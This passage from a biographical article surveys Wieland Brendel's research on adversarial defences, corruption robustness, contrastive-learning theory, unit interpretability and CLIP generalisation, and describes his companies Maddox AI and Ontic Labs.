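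The theory is also more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. The article's claim that networks always learn the easiest solution is close to circular unless ease can be measured independently. According to the article, ease depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the training objective and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have used the location shortcut in the star and moon experiment. But the article does not explain how these influences combine.

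### Thirteen broken defences

In the same year Brendel returned to testing defences against adversarial examples, as he had done with the Boundary Attack. He worked with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Nicholas Carlini of Google and Aleksander Madry of MIT. Tramèr, Carlini and Brendel contributed equally to the work. Brendel's group had tested Madry's adversarially trained digit classifier in 2018.

By then researchers agreed that a defence should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got around all of them. The defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their tests were incomplete. No single strategy worked against every defence, so the team concluded that testers have to tailor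 each attack to its target by hand. Earlier studies of this type had mainly shown that a defence failed, while this one concentrated on how to carry out the test.

The study seems to have raised the standard of evidence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes adaptive testing as a convention that researchers were quickly adopting. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention. Both claims are impressions rather than counts. The improved tests did not lead to stronger defences, however. The 2024 work names adversarial training as one of the few defences that kept any advantage, despite its poor performance.

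### Training with noise

In practice, most images that confuse a classifier have not been altered by an attacker. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), a study led by Evgenia Rusak, Lukas Schott and Roland Zimmermann with Brendel among the senior authors, looked at ordinary disturbances instead. It used ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test photographs with fifteen kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five strengths. A standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images correctly but only 39.2% of the damaged ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the damaged images to 29.1%.

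The team continued training the standard network on a mixture of clean images and images with added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by an independent random amount. Other researchers had tried noise and found little benefit against other kinds of damage. Rusak and colleagues found that the strength of the noise was crucial. Heavy noise worked best, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

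They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second, small network, the generator, which learned to produce the noise that most degraded the classifier's performance at a fixed overall strength. They trained the two networks alternately. The first version of the generator drew the noise for each pixel independently, while a later one could form patterns up to three pixels wide, a little like snow. To keep the classifier robust to earlier kinds of noise, the team also trained it on samples from older versions of the generator.

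| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean images | All damaged images | Damaged images, without the noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, small patterns, plus stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

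The last column matters most because three of the fifteen kinds of damage are themselves noise, and they account for more than half of the ten-point gain from Gaussian training. The smaller gain on the other twelve, from 42.3% to 47.1%, shows that training on noise also helps with damage the network has not seen. AugMix, a rival method that blends several random alterations of each picture, did better than Gaussian training on those twelve and on clean images. The best combination from Rusak and colleagues beat AugMix by only 0.2 points on the twelve and did 3.4 points worse on clean images. Training on plain noise also did slightly better than training on stylised images, which fits the later view that stylised training helped through variety rather than shape bias.

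### Recovering hidden factors

Noise training makes a network less sensitive to damage but does not explain what the network represents. Brendel started the 2021 project on contrastive learning to address that question. The problem resembles the one dPCA solves, but the underlying factors are unlabeled and weighted sums cannot undo the mixing. Brendel derived the theory with Zimmermann and Steffen Schneider, while Zimmermann and Yash Sharma ran the experiments.

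If a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour, determine each image x, then x = g(z), where z is the list of factors and g is the unknown process that turns them into an image. A network f, called the encoder, turns the image into a new list of numbers, f(x). The question is when f undoes g. An identifiability result is a proof that a learning method recovers the true factors, up to stated ambiguities.

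Contrastive learning trains the encoder on pairs of related images, such as neighbouring video frames or two altered copies of a photograph. The encoder should give related images similar outputs and unrelated images different ones. A common objective, InfoNCE, minimises the average of

−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s = f(x)·f(x̃) is the similarity of the outputs for a related pair, sᵢ is the similarity of the outputs for x and the i-th unrelated image, and τ is a positive constant. With one unrelated image and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 if the two similarities are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the related pair has similarity 1 and the unrelated pair has similarity 0.

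The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Different factors always produce different images.
- The factors lie on a sphere, which may have many dimensions, and all points on it are equally common.
- The factors z̃ of a related image cluster around z, with probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how tightly they cluster.
- The encoder is flexible enough to match this distribution, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited supply of unrelated images.

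The proof follows the path from the true factors to the encoder's output, h(z) = f(g(z)).

1. As the number of unrelated images grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between two distributions. One is the true distribution of related pairs. The other is the distribution that the encoder implies, proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ).
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are identical. With outputs of the right length, this means h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for every pair.
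3. So h preserves the angles between all points on the sphere. Only rotations and reflections do this, apart from a uniform change of scale.

The encoder therefore recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, although it has no access to g or z during training. A rotation can still mix factors. If it is 45 degrees, two factors come out as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. No information is lost, because weighted sums of these outputs recover the original factors, but neither output represents a single factor.

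A second theorem removes the rotation. It assumes the factors fill a region such as a box and replaces the dot product with a distance. Straight-line distances stay the same when the axes are rotated, so they cannot be used to identify the axes' directions. The sum of absolute differences can be used because it changes with rotation. For example, a step of length 1 along one axis measures 1.41 after a 45-degree turn. If the distribution of related pairs depends on such a distance and the objective uses the same one, each output matches one factor, up to order, sign and scale.

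Zimmermann and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with ten factors. They measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear regression could predict from the encoder's outputs. It predicted 99.4% when the main theorem's assumptions held, and at least 98.1% in eleven settings that violated them. But recovery dropped sharply when the factors as a whole clustered more tightly than related pairs did, since related and unrelated images then looked alike. Recovering factors one by one was less reliable. The average correlation with the true factors fell to between 44% and 60% in some settings where nothing fixed the direction of the axes.

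For a more realistic test, the team rendered 250,000 images of a coloured object under a spotlight. Ten factors set the object's position, rotation and colour, the colour of the ground, and the position and colour of the light.

| Training on the rendered images | Variation in the factors recovered |
|---|---|
| With labels, for comparison | 98.7% |
| Assumptions met | 96.7% |
| Wrong assumption about related pairs | 96.9% |
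| Outputs forced onto a sphere | 65.7% |
| Outputs on a sphere, related pairs from standard image alterations | 45.5% |

The paper suggests that contrastive learning works well in practice because it approximately inverts the process that generated the data. The table only partly supports this. The two weakest results come from the conditions closest to common practice, where encoders usually produce outputs on a sphere and related pairs are altered copies of one photograph. The paper attributes the first drop to a mismatch between factors that lie in a box and outputs that lie on a sphere, and the second to alterations that do not fit the assumed distribution. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the theorem does not yet cover the standard method well.

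The theory was more useful as a guide to choosing an objective. In real video, most factors barely change from one frame to the next, and a few change a lot. An objective built on this assumption was tested on outlines of pedestrians from street videos. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, it reached an average correlation of 77.1% with the true factors, compared with 66.1% for SlowVAE, the best earlier method, and 58.3% for an objective that assumed evenly spread changes. The advantage over SlowVAE almost disappeared when the frames were 0.15 seconds apart.

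### A school competition and an inspection company

Brendel also co-founded the Bundeswettbewerb Künstliche Intelligenz (BWKI), a national AI competition for secondary-school students. It has run since 2019, according to heise online's *AI against bee mortality*. The Tübingen AI Center organises it with funding from the Carl Zeiss Foundation. Students work alone or in teams of up to four, and the competition now also accepts entrants from Austria and Switzerland. Cyber Valley's *BWKI honors teams of students* describes one earlier round in which students submitted ideas in May and had half a year to build them.

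Ten teams competed in the final of the seventh round on 14 November 2025, the first final to be held in Frankfurt (BWKI, 2025). A 17-year-old from Stralsund won the €1,500 main prize for a project that generates text backwards as well as forwards to help explain how language models behave (Tübingen AI Center, *Outstanding students at the Federal Competition for Artificial Intelligence*).

His company, Layer7 AI, first worked with clients to identify uses for AI and built the systems for them, according to EU-Startups' *Layer7 AI*. It later specialised in the visual inspection of manufactured goods and changed its name to Maddox AI. In a job advertisement, *ML Engineering Manager (m/w/d)*, the company lists Bethge, Alexander Ecker and Brendel as part of its founding team and claims to have customers among Germany's thirty largest listed companies. Co-founder Peter Droege is the chief executive.

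Two business directories, Enterprise League (*Maddox AI*) and IoT For All (*Maddox AI*), list 2018 as Maddox AI's founding year, and IoT For All lists 11 to 50 employees. The company builds new inspection systems and upgrades existing cameras that reject too many good parts. By February 2026, manufacturers could use its software to train and test their own inspection models and to map where defects occur most often (Wiley Industry News, 2026).

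## Group leader at the Max Planck and ELLIS institutes, 2022 to 2026

Brendel joined the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as an independent group leader in May 2022, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The Max Planck institute is part of the Max Planck Society, which runs non-university research institutes across Germany. It lists sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart, six departments and a larger number of research groups, including Brendel's.

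In September 2023 he also became a Hector Endowed Fellow at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which had opened that July. He was one of its first four principal investigators, and it plans to recruit up to 15 in all. The institute has an endowment of €100 million from the Hector Foundation, after which the fellowships are named, and €25 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to Bernstein Network's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023). Its scientific director is Bernhard Schölkopf.

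Brendel won the 2023 German Pattern Recognition Award for his work on robust, generalisable and interpretable machine vision. His Emmy Noether and Open Philanthropy grants continued to fund his research in his new posts.

### How well people understand single units

Brendel had already begun a series of experiments on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network through its internal parts. Roland Zimmermann led most of the experiments, which measured how well people can tell what a single unit responds to.

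Feature visualisation is a popular tool for this. A computer adjusts an image step by step until it strongly excites one unit, and researchers guess from the image what the unit detects. The plain method produces noisy pictures, so its developers added rules that make them look better. This raises the question of how much researchers can learn about the network from the pictures.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested feature visualisation on people. Participants saw reference images for a unit of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. These were either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs that strongly excited the unit. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more.

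In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test images. But people who use such tools usually want to know how a network will react to real photographs, so the comparison is fair for that purpose. In a later experiment, Zimmermann and others asked participants to predict the effect of covering part of an image, and feature visualisations again helped no more than photographs did.

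In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then asked whether larger models are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units, so it has less need to make one unit respond to several unrelated features. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like those of people.

The team compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed all quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

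Even the 80% accuracy overstated how well people understood the units' usual behaviour, because the test used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance.

The study's main limits are that it did not include the largest vision models of the time and that it assumed each feature belongs to a single unit. If a network spreads its features across many units, poor scores for single units do not prove that the network as a whole is hard to understand.

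Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. Write E⁺ for the photographs that excite a unit most and E⁻ for those that excite it least. For a test photograph q, the method calculates

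Δ(q) = average similarity to E⁺ − average similarity to E⁻

The estimated probability of choosing correctly between an exciting photograph q⁺ and an unexciting one q⁻ is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger constant α pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to E⁺ and 0.3 to E⁻, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The two differences are 0.2 and −0.1, which are 0.3 apart. If α were 5, p would be σ(5 × 0.3) = σ(1.5), or about 82%. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

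The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that noise in the human data set for any method. The team also used the score to predict which 42 untested units would be easiest and which 42 hardest in each of two networks, and the results from 236 new participants matched the predictions. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the team made the predictions before collecting the data.

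Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between models seems to come from units that are almost impossible to interpret.

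The same pattern appeared within a single network. The average score of a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy improved. The paper suggests that networks first learn simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replace them with more complex ones. A first test of sparse autoencoders, a popular method for re-expressing a network's activity in terms of cleaner features, found no systematic improvement.

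These results do not prove that more accurate models have to be less interpretable, since the 835 models differ in many other ways. A high score also shows only that the images that most strongly activate a unit look alike, not that the unit does anything important. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

### Does CLIP really generalise?

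In a second line of research, the group returned to robustness. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet. This may be because it learned more general concepts, or simply because its hundreds of millions of training images from the web included many sketches and paintings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) began with the most obvious possible explanation, that some training images closely resemble the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and a standard test set of sketches. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch even more closely. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining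 images.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, but accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet that was equally accurate on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The first study acknowledged that its deletions left a gap. Removing images that resemble a sketch of a dog does not remove sketches of cats, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap by removing the whole style. The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases, and used most of the labels to train programs that sorted the remaining images. The "pruned" data from the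 first study still contained about 11 million renditions.

The team then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives the accuracy on test sets from which the team had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

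CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had seemed to generalise to new styles largely because it had already seen them in training, and wrote that this directly challenged their earlier paper. The two sets of results are compatible, however, because CLIP needs training examples of a style, but these do not have to closely match each test image.

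The loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so the researchers expect it to persist with larger training sets. They tested only a fairly small version of CLIP and rely on earlier studies for other model sizes. Some ability did carry over between styles, as models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Some differences between people and networks are easier to reduce. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, the 2026 study that Brendel co-authored with Felix Wichmann, found that blurring the test images makes classifiers' mistakes more human-like. To check whether blur was the best choice, the team had a computer search for the filter that best matched human errors, and the result was also a blurring filter. Blurring probably helps because people cannot see fine detail when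 an image appears only briefly. If so, part of the measured gap came from giving the networks more detail than people could see.

### Theories of what networks learn

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle familiar parts in new combinations, such as recognising a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. The 2021 theorem on contrastive learning did not guarantee this ability because it only covered images like those in training. Old combinations do not determine what new ones look like unless there are limits on how the hidden factors produce an image.

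Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed such a limit in *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024). Jack Brady led the work, and Brendel and Thomas Kipf of Google DeepMind were joint senior authors. Their principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the whole car can move without changing the street. Different objects may still affect each other in simple ways, as when one is reflected in another.

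In the mathematical version, a function f turns a list of factors z into an image. The factors fall into groups called slots, one for each concept. The team ranked interactions between two factors zᵢ and zⱼ by their complexity:

| Order | What the factors can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They affect different pixels | At each pixel, ∂f/∂zᵢ or ∂f/∂zⱼ is zero |
| 1 | They can affect the same pixel, but their effects simply add up | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 |
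| 2 | One can change the strength of the other's effect, but only at a constant rate | All third derivatives involving both are zero |

The central assumption is that, for some order n, factors in different slots never interact above order n, but if any slot is split into two parts, those parts do interact above order n. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is z₁z₂ + z₃z₄. The effect of z₁ depends on z₂ but not on z₃ or z₄, so this pixel fits n = 1 if z₁ and z₂ are in one slot and z₃ and z₄ are in the other.

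Brady and colleagues proved that a model can then learn to represent each concept separately and keep doing so for combinations it has never seen. Each version of a concept must still appear in training in some combination, and the proof of separation needs two further technical assumptions. The results cover n = 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers expect the proof to extend to higher orders. Earlier theories of visual objects are the cases n = 0 and n = 1.

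The theory also implies that training should make a model compress each image into no more factors than necessary, and should penalise interactions between slots when the model redraws the image. The team built this into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by penalising the attention weights that let slots influence the same part of an image. On two sets of computer-generated scenes, the transformer separated objects better than it did without the penalty, and about as well as models designed specifically for objects.

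The paper calls this comparison preliminary, and real scenes are harder. The theory requires each image to correspond to exactly one set of factors, a condition that fails when one object completely hides another.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), which Brendel wrote with Patrik Reizinger, David Klindt and others, concerns ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy. This standard training objective penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. The theory assumes that the hidden factors lie on a sphere and that each class has its own direction. Under these assumptions, the network's internal representation is provably a linear function of the true factors. If the representation always has length one, the function can only be a rotation or reflection.

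This is close to the 2021 result, but it needs only class labels instead of pairs of related images. In principle, weighted sums of the network's activity would be enough to recover the factors, much as dPCA recovers task variables from neural activity.

The theorem is largely compatible with Brendel's work on shortcut learning, in which classifiers ignore the factors that matter, because it assumes that the classes are varied enough to involve all the factors. A classifier with two labels, such as star and moon, does not need to represent ten factors separately. The theorem therefore helps to explain why classifiers trained on many classes often learn useful representations, but it does not guarantee that any particular classifier will avoid shortcuts.

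### From harvesting robots to Ontic Labs

Brendel's move into robotics seems to have begun with Polybot, a harvesting robot project supported by the Tübingen AI Center. In February 2025, Polybot received a seven-month grant of about €220,000 from SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, according to the University of Tübingen's *From research to startup* (2025). The grant was meant to help the team turn its research into a company.

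A much larger project followed in July 2026, when SPRIND selected Ontic Labs for its Next Frontier AI Challenge. Brendel founded the company with Omid Taheri, Mikel Zhobro, Gerard Pons-Moll and Georg Martius, and shares its scientific leadership, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). The founders are researchers and engineers from the University of Tübingen and the city's Max Planck and ELLIS institutes.

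Ontic Labs is developing world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. It aims to train one model on large amounts of video and use it in many kinds of robot. The University of Tübingen quotes Martius as saying that the model will learn from experience as well as video. According to Cyber Valley, the design combines the state of the scene, the robot's actions and its sensor readings in a shared representation. The founders hope that the model will learn about contact, forces and which parts belong to the same object without having this knowledge programmed in.

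The competition has three stages, as SPRIND (2026) describes:

| Stage | Teams | Funding per team |
|---|---|---|
| 1, until February 2027 | 10 | Up to €3 million |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8 million |
| 3, ending in autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million |

SPRIND takes no shares in return and plans to help the winners raise a billion euros each. Even the full €26.5 million would be small by the industry's standards. SPRIND points out that AMI Labs, a start-up in Paris, raised over a billion dollars in its first funding round.

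### Scale or understanding

In the ELLIS Institute's announcement of the company, Brendel argued that today's large AI models match patterns in the world without understanding it. "What's missing isn't scale — it's understanding," he said. This continues his earlier criticism of neural networks for shortcut learning.

Some of his group's results support him. Larger vision models were no easier to interpret, and CLIP did poorly on renditions after training on tens of millions of photographs. But the first CLIP study also provides evidence for scale. With close matches removed from its training data, CLIP still did about three times as well on sketches as expected of an ImageNet-trained network, which the group attributed to the size and diversity of that data. These experiments also used image models that are small by current standards, so they reveal little about what much larger video models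 can learn.

The work on interaction asymmetry makes Brendel's claim more precise. More data about familiar combinations cannot guarantee correct answers about new ones without some limit on how scenes are composed. This explains why scale might fail but doesn't show that it will, because a network can do well without a guarantee, and a large one may learn a suitable limit from data by itself.

Ontic Labs also depends on scale, since it plans to learn from large amounts of video. It therefore disagrees with other AI companies mainly about what a model should learn from its data. A fair test would compare its world model with a conventional one trained on the same videos. SPRIND required each team to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as data efficiency or energy use. If robots using Ontic's model met that standard by learning new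 tasks from a tenth of the usual data, that would be good evidence for Brendel's position.
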